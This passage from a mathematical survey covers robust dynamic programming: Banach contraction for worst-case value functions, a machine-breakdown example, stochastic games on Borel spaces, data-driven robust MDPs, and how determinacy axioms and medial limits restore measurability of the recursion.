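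Neufeld and colleagues do allow losses that grow linearly, if the sets of models are compact in a stronger topology, in which convergence also implies convergence of means. A family of distributions with finitely many parameters qualifies if the distributions depend continuously on the parameters in that topology and the parameters' allowed ranges are compact and continuous. They also require a constant $C$ such that every model satisfies $E_P[1 + |y|] \le C(1 + |x|)$, and a discount factor $\beta$ below $1/C$. For example, if the state can grow by 5% per period, $\beta$ must be below $1/1.05 \approx 0.952$. Otherwise growth can cancel the discounting and make the total loss infinite.

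### Infinite horizons

With infinitely many periods there is no last period from which to start. Discounting replaces it, because applying $T$ brings any two bounded value functions closer together. Let $d$ be the largest difference between $V$ and $W$ at any state. Then $V \le W + d$, so for every action and model

$$E_P[c + \beta V] \le E_P[c + \beta W] + \beta d.$$

Taking the supremum over models and then the infimum over actions preserves this inequality, so $TV \le TW + \beta d$. Exchanging $V$ and $W$ gives the reverse bound, and therefore

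$$\|TV - TW\| \le \beta \|V - W\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute value over all states. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the equation $V = TV$ has exactly one bounded continuous solution, and repeated application of $T$ converges to it from any bounded continuous starting function.

We still have to show that this solution is the value of the infinite-horizon problem. Suppose the decision maker uses the same rule $f$ in every period, and its choices come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum in $TV$ at every state. Write $T_f$ for the one-step operator with the action fixed by $f$. Then $T_f V \le V + \varepsilon$, and applying $T_f$ repeatedly gives

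$$T_f^n V \le V + \varepsilon(1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{n-1}) \le V + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}.$$

The left side is the worst-case loss over $n$ periods, including a final loss of $\beta^n V$. This last term goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the rule's total worst-case loss is at most $V + \varepsilon/(1-\beta)$. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* contains the same calculation for a single model, with one-step errors of $\varepsilon(1-\beta)$ that add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

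If nature uses the kernel $P^*(x,a)$ in every period, no plan has a total expected loss below $V$, because each action leads to an expected current loss plus discounted future value of at least $V(x)$. This kernel does not depend on time or on the plan, so requiring nature to use one kernel forever would not change the value, although such a restriction can matter when the horizon is finite.

### A machine that breaks down

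A machine is either working or broken. Each period that begins with the machine broken costs 1. A working machine breaks down with probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and a broken one starts working again with probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The discount factor is 0.9.

Being broken is worse, so the worst chances are 0.2 for a breakdown and 0.5 for a repair. The values satisfy

$$V_w = 0.9\,(0.8\,V_w + 0.2\,V_b), \qquad V_b = 1 + 0.9\,(0.5\,V_w + 0.5\,V_b).$$

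The first equation gives $V_w = \tfrac{9}{14} V_b$. Substituting this into the second gives $V_b = 280/73 \approx 3.84$ and $V_w = 180/73 \approx 2.47$. Under the most favourable chances, the values would be about 2.32 and 1.10.

Instead of solving the equations directly, we can start from zero and apply $T$ repeatedly. The first iterate is 1 for broken and 0 for working, the second is 1.45 and 0.18, and the third is about 1.73 and 0.39. Since the total loss cannot exceed $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the error after $n$ steps is at most $10 \times 0.9^n$. This bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 66 steps, though 54 are enough in this example.

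Now suppose that in each period when the machine works, the owner can pay 0.1 to have it serviced, which keeps the chance of a breakdown at 0.1.

| Plan | Worst-case loss, working | Worst-case loss, broken |
|---|---|---|
| Never service | 2.466 | 3.836 |
| Always service | 2.266 | 3.672 |

Servicing is optimal, although an owner who trusted a breakdown chance of 0.1 would have no reason to pay for it. Skipping one service and then following the optimal plan raises the worst-case loss by 0.027. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 0.27 for an owner who never services the machine, and the actual error is 0.20. The bound is exact if there is only one state and the worse action raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ in every period.

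For larger problems, Neufeld and colleagues approximate the repeated application of $T$ with neural networks. They train trading strategies on five US technology stocks and test them in three later periods of fewer than 100 trading days each. With no penalty for risk, the strategy based on a single model loses 1.04 in a falling market and gains 0.85 in a rising one. With a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05, the strategy gains 0.08 and 0.36 respectively. With radius 0.3, it hardly trades. Three short periods are weak evidence for any particular radius. The algorithm also compares only a finite sample of models, ten in these tests, so it can miss the worst model in the ball.

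### Semicontinuous losses

A decision maker who minimises needs only lower semicontinuity, which rules out upward jumps in the limit. A fixed ordering fee, which is zero for no order and $K$ for any positive order, has this property.

Suppose that $c$ and $V$ are lower semicontinuous and bounded below. The expected loss is then lower semicontinuous in $(x,a,P)$. Its supremum over models is also lower semicontinuous if the sets $\mathcal{P}(x,a)$ are lower hemicontinuous, by the second half of the proof of Berge's theorem. If the action sets are compact and upper hemicontinuous, the infimum over actions is lower semicontinuous too, and some action attains it. The sets of models need not be compact. A worst model may therefore not exist, only nearly worst ones, but there is still an optimal action. *The Principle of Optimality* lists the single-model version of this case, for upper semicontinuous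 rewards, and notes that a Borel rule attains the optimum.

### Stochastic games with conditions on one player

The conditions so far also restrict how losses and models vary with the state. A theorem on zero-sum stochastic games drops this restriction, and it puts topological conditions on the actions of only one player. Nowak, in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Borel State Spaces*, considers a player who pays and a player who receives. Here the decision maker pays, and nature receives. Both may randomise, and neither sees the other's current move, so this corresponds to a set of models that is rectangular by state. The sets of available moves, the loss and the transition probabilities are Borel, and the loss is bounded below. There are three further conditions:

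- The decision maker has a compact set of actions in every state.
- For each state and each move by nature, the loss is lower semicontinuous in the decision maker's action.
- For each state and each move by nature, the probability of every Borel set of next states is continuous in the decision maker's action.

Under these conditions, if $V$ is upper semianalytic and bounded below and the one-step values are finite, the one-step value is again upper semianalytic. The decision maker has an optimal universally measurable rule, and nature has an $\varepsilon$-optimal one for every $\varepsilon > 0$. If losses are bounded, the discounted game has a unique bounded upper semianalytic value function, and the rules can be stationary.

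The proof first uses Ky Fan's minimax theorem to exchange the minimum and the supremum, so the minimum over the decision maker's randomised actions can be taken for each fixed move by nature, and the supremum afterwards. The minimum is over an uncountable set, but Nowak approximates the loss from below by functions that are continuous in the action. For these functions, a countable dense set of randomised actions gives the same infimum, and the infimum of countably many upper semianalytic functions is upper semianalytic. Compactness ensures that the minima converge as the approximation improves. The final supremum over nature's moves preserves upper semianalyticity by the usual projection argument.

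As Nowak remarks, Gödel's result on coanalytic projections again blocks the proof without semicontinuity, so the theorem is close to the limit of what can be proved in standard set theory.

The condition on transition probabilities is stronger than weak continuity, because an upper semianalytic $V$ may jump anywhere. It holds for a shop that orders up to a level $a$ and faces a demand $D$ with a density, because the distribution of the remaining stock $a - D$ shifts smoothly with $a$. It fails if nature may also choose an exact demand, because the distribution of the remaining stock is then concentrated at a single point that moves with $a$.

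Portfolio problems usually violate the condition. Let the state consist of a stock's price and the investor's wealth. An investor who holds $h$ units ends the period on a line with slope $h$ through the current state. If the price change has a density, the line with slope 1 has probability 1 when $h = 1$ and probability 0 for every other $h$. The theorem therefore does not replace the convexity arguments used for these problems.

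Nowak reports that when the criterion is undiscounted total loss and losses are bounded and nonnegative, the value is the smallest nonnegative solution of the one-step equation. The decision maker still has an optimal stationary rule, but nature's nearly optimal rule may have to depend on the initial state. Nowak notes that the one-step theorem is also relevant to the games Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth studied, in which the payoff is the upper limit of a sequence.

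Nowak also states the two-sided version. If both players have compact action sets that vary continuously with the state, losses are bounded and continuous, and transitions are weakly continuous in all variables, the value is continuous and both players have optimal Borel stationary rules.

### Models estimated from data

In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) assumes that the next state is $F(x,a,w)$, where $F$ is a known function and $w$ is a random disturbance with an unknown distribution $\mu$. The decision maker has $N$ independent observations of $w$ and considers every distribution in a ball of radius $r$ around the empirical distribution, which gives each observation weight $1/N$. The action sets are compact and vary continuously with the state, $F$ and the costs are continuous, and the costs are bounded and nonnegative. The ball must be weakly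 compact, but it is automatically continuous in the state and action because it does not depend on them. Under these assumptions, the robust problem has a unique value function and an optimal stationary rule.

Ramani then asks how well this rule performs under the true distribution. If $\mu$ lies in the ball, the robust value is an upper bound on the rule's true expected cost from every initial state. If $r$ is chosen so that the ball contains $\mu$ with probability 95%, this bound holds with probability at least 95%. If $r$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, and convergence in the distance that defines the ball implies weak convergence, both the robust value and the rule's true cost converge to the optimum with probability 1.

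Solving the problem for the empirical distribution alone gives no comparable guarantee. In Ramani's counterexample, the probability that the estimated cost is at least as large as the true cost of the chosen rule is exactly 0.5 for every odd sample size and never exceeds 0.75.

The choice of distance matters when outcomes are continuous. If $\mu$ has a density, its relative entropy with respect to any empirical distribution is infinite, so no relative entropy ball of finite radius around an empirical distribution contains it. Its total variation distance from any empirical distribution is 1, the maximum. Wasserstein balls avoid this problem but may require a lot of data. For a disturbance with $m \ge 3$ dimensions, under further conditions on tails and smoothness, Ramani's sufficient sample size grows like $\delta^{-m}$ for a target error $\delta$. With ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies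 that sample size by 1,024.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* obtains a rate that does not depend on the dimension in this way. The action set is finite, and nature mixes finitely many transition kernels that are weakly continuous in the state, with weights that may differ between states. The method samples from these kernels without knowing them and needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy whose average value over initial states is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

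The method replaces the value functions with linear combinations of chosen features. Alternating $T$ with least-squares fitting can diverge, because $T$ is a contraction for the largest error over all states, while least squares controls an average error. Some earlier methods avoided this by assuming a nominal model under which every event is at least $\beta$ times as likely as under any other allowed model. The machine example violates this condition, because the nominal repair chance would have to be above 0.63 to satisfy it for a model with repair chance 0.7, and below 0.55 for a model with repair chance 0.5.

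The new method needs no such assumption, but it requires the process to forget its initial state at a geometric rate. Its accuracy is also limited by how well the features fit. With $\beta = 0.9$, the theorem covers only target errors at least 128,000 times the error of the fit. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values never exceed 10, and the theorem is uninformative unless the fit is accurate to about 0.00008. The paper leaves Wasserstein balls to future work.

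*Policy Gradient Learning* treats Wasserstein balls with a finite horizon and compact sets of states and actions. It computes how the worst-case value changes with the parameters of a randomised policy. The worst model may switch abruptly as the policy changes, just as the worst chance of "up" in the two-period tree switched when the exit fee fell. At such a point several models are equally bad, and the worst-case loss increases in any given direction at the largest of the rates under those models. The calculation therefore does not require differentiating the worst model. The paper suggests that growth and moment conditions could replace compactness of the state space, but does not prove this. It also requires policies to vary continuously with the state, which an optimal rule need not do.

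### Models that violate the conditions

Many ordinary models contain thresholds. Suppose an investor allows daily price moves of up to 10%, but up to 20% once the price has fallen to 80. Moves near 20% are then allowed at 80 but not just above it, so lower hemicontinuity fails. If the larger range applies only strictly below 80, lower hemicontinuity holds but upper hemicontinuity fails. Berge's theorem covers neither version, but the argument for semicontinuous losses covers the second. The investor can restore continuity by letting the limit rise gradually from 10% to 20% as the price falls from 81 to 80. This only enlarges the sets of models, so the new value is an upper bound on the original one.

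Losses with thresholds behave similarly. A penalty for negative wealth is lower semicontinuous, but not if it also applies at zero. A state that records whether a price has ever touched a barrier also jumps, because two almost identical price paths can produce different records.

Sets of models may not be compact because probability can escape to infinity. On the real line, a total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the decision maker's estimate includes models that move a tenth of the estimate's mass to any point $n$, and as $n$ grows these models have no limit in the ball. Sets defined by absolute continuity may not be closed. For example, martingale measures with a density with respect to the uniform distribution on [80, 120] can concentrate ever more closely around 80 and 120, but the limiting distribution on those two points has no density.

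Finally, portfolios of unlimited size do not form a compact set. Nutz's method for handling this relies on convex losses, so an investor with unrestricted holdings, nonconvex losses and a model with thresholds may not be covered by any of these theorems.

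## Extra axioms of set theory that restore the general recursion

Most theorems so far control the infimum over actions by restricting the problem, for example to countably many actions, convex losses or continuous models. Another approach is to leave the problem unrestricted and add axioms about sets. The usual axioms of mathematics, ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), do not settle whether the value functions of the general recursion are measurable. Some additional axioms imply that they are, and the recursion then works for all Borel problems and many others.

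### Projective sets

The analytic sets form the class $\Sigma^1_1$, and the coanalytic sets form the class $\Pi^1_1$. For each $n \geq 1$, the class $\Sigma^1_{n+1}$ consists of the projections of $\Pi^1_n$ sets, and $\Pi^1_{n+1}$ consists of the complements of $\Sigma^1_{n+1}$ sets. A set is *projective* if it belongs to one of these classes. The sets in both $\Sigma^1_n$ and $\Pi^1_n$ form the class $\Delta^1_n$, and $\Delta^1_1$ is the class of Borel sets. Each class contains every class with a lower subscript, and the containment is strict on an uncountable Polish space.

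Projecting a set corresponds to "there is", and taking the complement, projecting, and taking the complement again corresponds to "for every". The recursion alternates between these quantifiers because $V_t(\omega) < c$ means that there are an action and a number $c' < c$ such that the action's expected loss is below $c'$ under every model. Let $f_t(\omega, a)$ be the worst-case expected loss of action $a$ after history $\omega$, and suppose the final loss is Borel and the one-step sets have analytic graphs. The sets that arise then belong to the following classes.

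| Set | Class |
|---|---|
| $\{V_T < c\}$ | Borel |
| $\{f_{T-1} > c\}$ | $\Sigma^1_1$ |
| $\{V_{T-1} < c\}$ | $\Sigma^1_2$ |
| $\{f_{T-2} > c\}$ | $\Sigma^1_3$ |
| $\{V_{T-2} < c\}$ | $\Sigma^1_4$ |

Each row adds a complement and a projection to the one before. Expectations, when they exist, do not raise the class. With $k$ periods left, the set $\{V_{T-k} < c\}$ is therefore in $\Sigma^1_{2k}$, so a problem with ten periods may lead to $\Sigma^1_{20}$ sets. These are upper bounds, and most problems one can write down stay far below them. But ZFC proves universal measurability only for the first two rows, and the coanalytic counterexample arises in the third.

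### Games with infinitely many moves

The axioms that restore the general recursion are about infinite games. Let $A$ be a set of infinite sequences of natural numbers. Players I and II take turns naming natural numbers forever, starting with Player I, and both see all earlier moves. Player I wins if the resulting sequence is in $A$; otherwise Player II wins. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing moves that wins against every play by the other side, and $A$ is *determined* if one of the players has such a strategy. For example, the set of bounded sequences is determined, because Player II wins by playing 1, 2, 3, … whatever Player I does.

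Carassus and Ferhoune explain that the game is always determined if it ends after a fixed number of moves. Player I has a winning strategy if there is a first move such that for every reply there is a next move, and so on, that leads into $A$. If this is false, Player II has a winning strategy, because for every first move there is a reply such that for every next move there is another reply, and so on, that leads out of $A$. With infinitely many moves, we cannot negate the statement by exchanging "there is" and "for every" one at a time.

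ZFC proves that every Borel set is determined, and it proves no more general result of this kind. It also proves that some set is not determined, so an axiom can only extend determinacy to a larger class of sets. Two such axioms matter here:

- **Analytic determinacy** covers every set that one can form from analytic sets by finitely many unions, intersections and complements.
- **Projective determinacy** covers every projective set.

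### From games to measurable sets

The recursion uses two consequences of these axioms. The sets that arise are universally measurable, and one can choose points from them measurably.

A covering game shows how determinacy leads to measurability. Let $A$ be a $\Sigma^1_2$ subset of $[0,1]$, the projection of a coanalytic subset $C$ of the unit square, and fix $\varepsilon > 0$. In round $n$, Player I names the next binary digits of two numbers $x$ and $y$. Player II replies with finitely many intervals with rational endpoints and total length at most $\varepsilon/8^n$. Player I wins if $(x,y)$ is in $C$ and $x$ is outside all of Player II's intervals. We can encode the moves as natural numbers, so analytic determinacy gives one of the players a winning strategy.

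If Player I has a winning strategy, the numbers $x$ that the strategy can produce form an analytic subset of $A$. This subset has positive measure, because otherwise Player II could cover it and win.

If Player II has one, consider its replies to all possible moves by Player I. There are $4^n$ ways for Player I to play the first $n$ rounds, so the intervals in all these replies have total length at most

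$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 4^n \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{8^n} = \varepsilon.$$

They cover $A$, because if some $x$ in $A$ lay in none of the intervals, Player I could win by playing the digits of $x$ and of a suitable $y$.

Removing from $A$ a Borel subset of the largest possible measure leaves a $\Sigma^1_2$ set that contains no measurable set of positive measure, so Player I cannot have a winning strategy. Player II therefore has one for every $\varepsilon$, so the remainder has measure zero and $A$ is Lebesgue measurable. The same holds for other probability measures, since those without point masses differ from Lebesgue measure only by a relabelling. With projective determinacy, $C$ can be any projective set, so every projective set is universally measurable.

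Selection from $\Sigma^1_2$ sets requires no axioms beyond ZFC. Yu uses a theorem of Motokiti Kondô, provable in ZFC, which states that every $\Sigma^1_2$ set in a product space contains the graph of a function defined on its whole projection, and that this graph is also $\Sigma^1_2$. The preimage of a Borel set under this function is a projection of part of the graph, so it is $\Sigma^1_2$ too. Analytic determinacy is needed only to make these preimages measurable. For higher classes, projective determinacy also provides the selectors, by a much harder proof. The result extends the Jankov–von Neumann theorem from analytic to projective sets.

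### A minimax theorem for infinite horizons

Yu applies analytic determinacy to a problem with infinitely many periods, in which a controller and an opponent act simultaneously in each period. The opponent knows all past states and actions, while the controller knows only the past states and its own past actions. Both may randomise, and each player's set of allowed actions has an analytic graph.

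Yu also makes the absolute continuity assumption from the discussion of Borel rules, that the opponent cannot change the null sets of what the controller observes up to any finite time. This holds, for instance, if the next state has a strictly positive density and the opponent can change only that density. Suppose monthly returns are normally distributed, and the opponent picks the mean and the standard deviation from bounded intervals that exclude a standard deviation of zero. Every normal density is positive everywhere, so the condition holds. The condition concerns only finite stretches of returns, so it holds even though two different constant means would give mutually singular distributions for the infinite sequence.

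The assumption lets Yu treat a whole policy as a single point. The starting state and the two players' policies determine a distribution $p$ of the complete sequence of states and actions. We can recover the controller's policy from $p$ as the conditional distribution of its actions given its observations, but only outside a null set of $p$. If the opponent changes policy, the new distribution $p'$ must have the same conditional distributions for the controller. Under the assumption, that set is also null for $p'$, so we can ignore it. This would fail if the controller could see the opponent's actions, because different actions by the opponent would then give the controller's observations different null sets.

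The problem now has a single infimum over $p$ followed by a single supremum over $p'$, both over analytic sets, however many periods there are. The set of starting states whose value is below $c$ is therefore in $\Sigma^1_2$, and analytic determinacy is enough. The period-by-period count gave $\Sigma^1_{2k}$ because it didn't combine all the controller's choices into one.

The theorem states that the optimal value is a universally measurable function of the starting state. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the controller has a universally measurable policy that is $\varepsilon$-optimal from every starting state and exactly optimal from every state that has an optimal policy. No compactness or continuity assumptions are needed. The loss may be any upper semianalytic function of the distribution $p'$, including discounted cost, long-run average cost and average value at risk.

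For discounted costs, Yu then derives the recursion. Let $c(x,a,b)$ be a bounded, upper semianalytic cost when the controller plays $a$ and the opponent plays $b$ in state $x$, and let $q$ be the distribution of the next state. The optimal value satisfies

$$V(x) = \inf_{\nu} \sup_{b} \int \Big( c(x,a,b) + \beta \int V(y)\, q(dy \mid x,a,b) \Big)\, \nu(da),$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the controller's randomised actions in state $x$.

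The proof starts with an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. Its continuation after the first period is a policy for the new state, and the opponent has a measurable rule that gives a near-optimal response in every case. The controller's loss from then on is therefore at least $V(y) - \varepsilon$, so $V$ is at least as large as the right side, up to an error that vanishes with $\varepsilon$. For the reverse inequality, the controller can choose any randomised action first and then follow the $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. $V$ is the only bounded, universally measurable solution, and iterating the right side from zero converges uniformly to $V$.

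If the criterion is the upper limit of the expected average cost, Yu obtains only an inequality, namely that the value at a state is at most the expected value at the next state that the controller can guarantee.

### Functions that stay in their class

Carassus and Ferhoune assume projective determinacy and keep the recursion one period at a time, without Yu's condition on null sets. Their main tool is the *projectively measurable* function. A function is projectively measurable if there is a number $n$ such that the preimage of every Borel set is in $\Delta^1_n$.

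The number must be the same for all Borel sets, because the projective sets are not closed under countable unions. For every $n \geq 2$, choose a set $A_n$ that is in $\Sigma^1_n$ but not in $\Sigma^1_{n-1}$, and place a copy of $A_n$ at the integer $n$. Each copy is projective, but their union is not. If the union were in $\Sigma^1_m$ for some $m \geq 1$, then its part at the integer $m+1$ would be too, but that part is a copy of $A_{m+1}$, which is not in $\Sigma^1_m$.

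The table shows how the class number can grow. "Level $p$" means that preimages of Borel sets are in $\Delta^1_p$.

| Operation | Level of the result | Is projective determinacy assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, difference or product of two functions at level $p$ | $p$ | No |
| Countable supremum or infimum of functions that are all at level $p$ | $p$ | No |
| Composition of functions at levels $p$ and $q$ | $p + q$ | No |
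| Supremum or infimum of a level-$q$ function over a $\Delta^1_p$ set | $p + q + 1$ | No |
| Integral of a level-$p$ function against a level-$r$ kernel | $p + r + 2$ | Yes |

Differences, uncountable infima and compositions can all take a function out of the upper semianalytic class, but they preserve projective measurability. A problem with finitely many periods uses finitely many operations, so all its value functions are projectively measurable. With infinitely many periods, the value functions' levels in the projective hierarchy may grow without limit, so their limit need not be projectively measurable. The limit is still universally measurable. With bounded discounted losses the convergence is also uniform, so a nearly optimal rule for a long finite horizon can replace one derived from the limit.

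The axiom is needed for integrals partly because the projective class must not depend on the measure. Let $A$ be the projection of a projective set $C$. Under projective determinacy, for each probability measure $\mu$, $C$ has a Borel subset whose projection has the same $\mu$-probability as $A$. So $\mu(A) \geq r$ exactly when $C$ has a Borel subset whose projection has $\mu$-probability at least $r$. We can encode Borel sets by infinite 0–1 sequences, so the condition that such a subset exists can be written as a projection. Carassus and Ferhoune show in this way that the set of measures with $\mu(A) \geq r$ is in the same class $\Sigma^1_n$ as $A$.

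The extra axioms also leave the convention for undefined expectations open. Carassus and Ferhoune count an expected loss of the form $\infty - \infty$ as $+\infty$, the cautious choice for someone guarding against losses. With upper semianalytic functions, this convention could produce a sum that is not upper semianalytic.

### Investors with nonconcave utility

With these tools, the investor's recursion needs no special form. Prices and losses only have to be projectively measurable, and the one-step sets are convex with projective graphs. The value functions follow Nutz's recursion but take the infimum over all portfolios, not only rational ones. The utility need only be nondecreasing in wealth, so it may have jumps, and wealth may become negative.

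An axiom about measurability does not guarantee that an optimal portfolio exists, so Carassus and Ferhoune also assume no arbitrage and some integrability under individual models. Their most important condition on the utility is that the utility of large gains grows at most like some power of wealth, while the disutility of large debts grows at least like a higher power. An investor with utility $\sqrt{w}$ for gains and $-|w|^{0.8}$ for debts, who avoids risk above zero and seeks it below, meets this condition. If both powers were equal to $p$, an investor with no initial wealth who scaled up a position by $\lambda$ would multiply its worst-case expected utility by $\lambda^p$, so any favourable position would be worth enlarging without limit.

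Their first theorem gives a strategy and bounds its error. If the strategy is admissible, its worst-case expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most the largest expected jump of the utility immediately above the final wealth. Suppose the loss at final wealth $w$ is $-w$ for $w \leq 0$ and $-1$ for $w > 0$, the investor starts with nothing, and the price change is standard normal under the only model. A holding $h \neq 0$ then has an expected loss of about $0.4|h| - 0.5$. This approaches the infimum of $-0.5$ as $h$ shrinks to 0, but no holding attains it, because $h = 0$ gives a loss of 0. The theorem's strategy is to hold nothing, which has an error of 0.5. The bound is 1, the size of the jump.

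If the investor also receives the bonus of 1 at exactly zero wealth, the loss becomes lower semicontinuous and holding nothing is optimal. In general, the strategy is exactly optimal whenever it is admissible and the loss is lower semicontinuous in wealth.

The second theorem gives conditions that guarantee admissibility. It covers a large class of lower semicontinuous losses, including those of investors who seek risk below some level of wealth. Its moment conditions resemble those of Blanchard and Carassus. They apply to the price changes and to the reciprocals $1/\alpha_t^P$, which grow as a model comes closer to allowing arbitrage. But the bounds can differ between models, so one can check each model separately. The reciprocals need checking only for models that meet the theorem's no-arbitrage condition.

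That unusual condition required the set to contain a single model $P^*$ with two properties at every node outside a polar set. The price moves possible under $P^*$ span the same directions as the moves possible under all models together, and no portfolio can profit from them without risk. In the two-period hedging example, the model with independent uniform moves has both properties, but a model in which the price certainly rises by 20 does not have both.

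Carassus and Ferhoune proved that such a model rules out arbitrage and conjectured the converse. Boistard and colleagues proved it in 2025, again under projective determinacy, so the ordinary no-arbitrage condition is enough for the existence theorems. They first show that the nodes without arbitrage form a projective set, then select a suitable one-step model at each of these nodes. The result for a single model follows as a special case because the graph of a projectively measurable kernel is always projective. This argument does not work in the framework of Bouchard and Nutz, because the graph of a universally measurable kernel need not be analytic.

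### Should a theorem about decisions depend on such axioms?

It seems odd that the existence of a good investment plan should depend on assumptions about infinite games. ZFC cannot prove projective determinacy, and other axioms contradict it. One of these is Gödel's axiom that every set is constructible, which implies that some $\Sigma^1_2$ set is not measurable and that the general recursion fails for some Borel problem. Someone who has no view on these axioms has no reason to believe a theorem that uses one of them.

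Without extra axioms, we have to give up the general theorem, because it cannot be proved in ZFC. For gambling problems with Borel data, the exact assumption needed is known: Carassus and Ferhoune report an earlier result that all value functions of these problems are universally measurable if and only if all $\Sigma^1_2$ sets are. ZFC does not prove that all $\Sigma^1_2$ sets are universally measurable, so anyone who uses such a recursion without restrictions is already assuming more than ZFC.

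The case for projective determinacy comes from set theory. A *large cardinal* is an infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove its existence. Martin and Steel showed that projective determinacy holds if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, which are one type of large cardinal. Projective determinacy in turn allows one to construct models of set theory that contain Woodin cardinals. Several other axioms with no obvious connection to projective sets also imply it. Boistard and colleagues quote Hugh Woodin calling it "the correct axiom for the projective sets". Nobody has derived a contradiction from it, but ZFC cannot prove that there is none.

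This case is respectable, but it persuades only those who find large cardinals plausible. It also supports a stronger assumption than the recursion requires. According to Carassus and Ferhoune, Woodin asked in 1981 whether projective determinacy would follow if all projective sets were Lebesgue measurable, allowed projective selections and had one further regularity property, and a negative answer was found in 1997.

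Yu's theorem depends on much less, because its proof uses analytic determinacy only to show that $\Sigma^1_2$ sets are universally measurable. Carassus and Ferhoune mention that this also follows from Martin's axiom together with the failure of the continuum hypothesis. (The continuum hypothesis states that every uncountable set of real numbers has as many elements as the whole real line. Martin's axiom follows from it but can also hold when it is false.) These two assumptions are together consistent with ZFC if ZFC itself is consistent. The objection is therefore much weaker against Yu's theorem than against a recursion that moves up two classes in every period.

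If one can compute the value functions of a single concrete problem and see that they are Borel or upper semianalytic, the recursion needs only ZFC. The axiom matters for theorems that cover every problem of a general kind, including those whose value functions nobody can describe.

### What other general methods cost

Some work in robust finance avoids determinacy but relies on a different unprovable assumption. To prove that an optimal strategy exists, one often takes a sequence of better and better strategies and looks for a limit. Suitable averages of the sequence converge almost surely when there is a single reference measure, but without one, the averages that work may depend on the model. *Duality Theory for Robust Utility Maximisation* (2020) gives this as the main reason for using *medial limits*.

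A medial limit assigns a number to every bounded sequence. *Robust expected utility maximization with medial limits* (2017) defines it as a positive linear rule whose value always lies between the lower and upper limits of the sequence. If one applies the rule at each point to a bounded sequence of universally measurable functions $X_n$, the result must also be universally measurable, and

$$E_P\big[\operatorname{lim\,med} X_n\big] = \operatorname{lim\,med} E_P[X_n]$$

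must hold for every probability measure $P$.

For example, let $X_n(x)$ be the $n$-th binary digit of a number $x$ in $[0,1]$. For almost every $x$, these digits have no ordinary limit. With the axiom of choice, one can define rules that assign 0 or 1 to every sequence of digits and respect ordinary limits, sums and products, but the resulting function of $x$ is not measurable. The medial limit of the digits must be a measurable function of $x$, and it doesn't change if we alter finitely many digits, so it is constant almost everywhere. Its expectation under the uniform distribution is 1/2, so the constant is 1/2.

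ZFC does not prove that medial limits exist, but they do exist under the continuum hypothesis. *Robust utility maximization with nonlinear continuous semimartingales* (2022) notes that Martin's axiom is enough. Researchers have used medial limits to construct stochastic integrals for many models at once, to find hedges in discrete time, and to extend results on exponential utility to other bounded, concave utilities.

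Medial limits cannot replace determinacy when losses are not convex. A medial limit behaves like an average, so if strategies alternate between holding no shares and holding one, their medial limit may be half a share. When the loss is convex, the loss of an average strategy is at most the average of the strategies' losses, but without convexity it may be much larger.

A third approach stays within ZFC but allows probabilities that are only finitely additive. Such a probability can be defined on all subsets of a space, so every bounded function has an expectation. Yu mentions that Maitra and Sudderth used these probabilities in stochastic games to avoid both continuity conditions and measurability problems. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem also requires only finite additivity, so the approach fits the axioms behind the worst-case criterion.

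But these expectations can exceed the cost of every possible outcome. For example, some finitely additive probability on the positive integers gives every finite set probability zero. If outcome $n$ costs $1 - 1/n$, the expected cost under this probability is exactly 1. Such a probability attains the supremum in the first section's example, which no ordinary model attains.

The order of integration can matter too. If two integers are drawn independently from this probability, the chance that the second exceeds the first is 1 given any value of the first, but 0 given any value of the second. Backward recursion integrates over the second integer first, so it gives 1. With countably additive probabilities, Fubini's theorem guarantees that both orders give the same answer.
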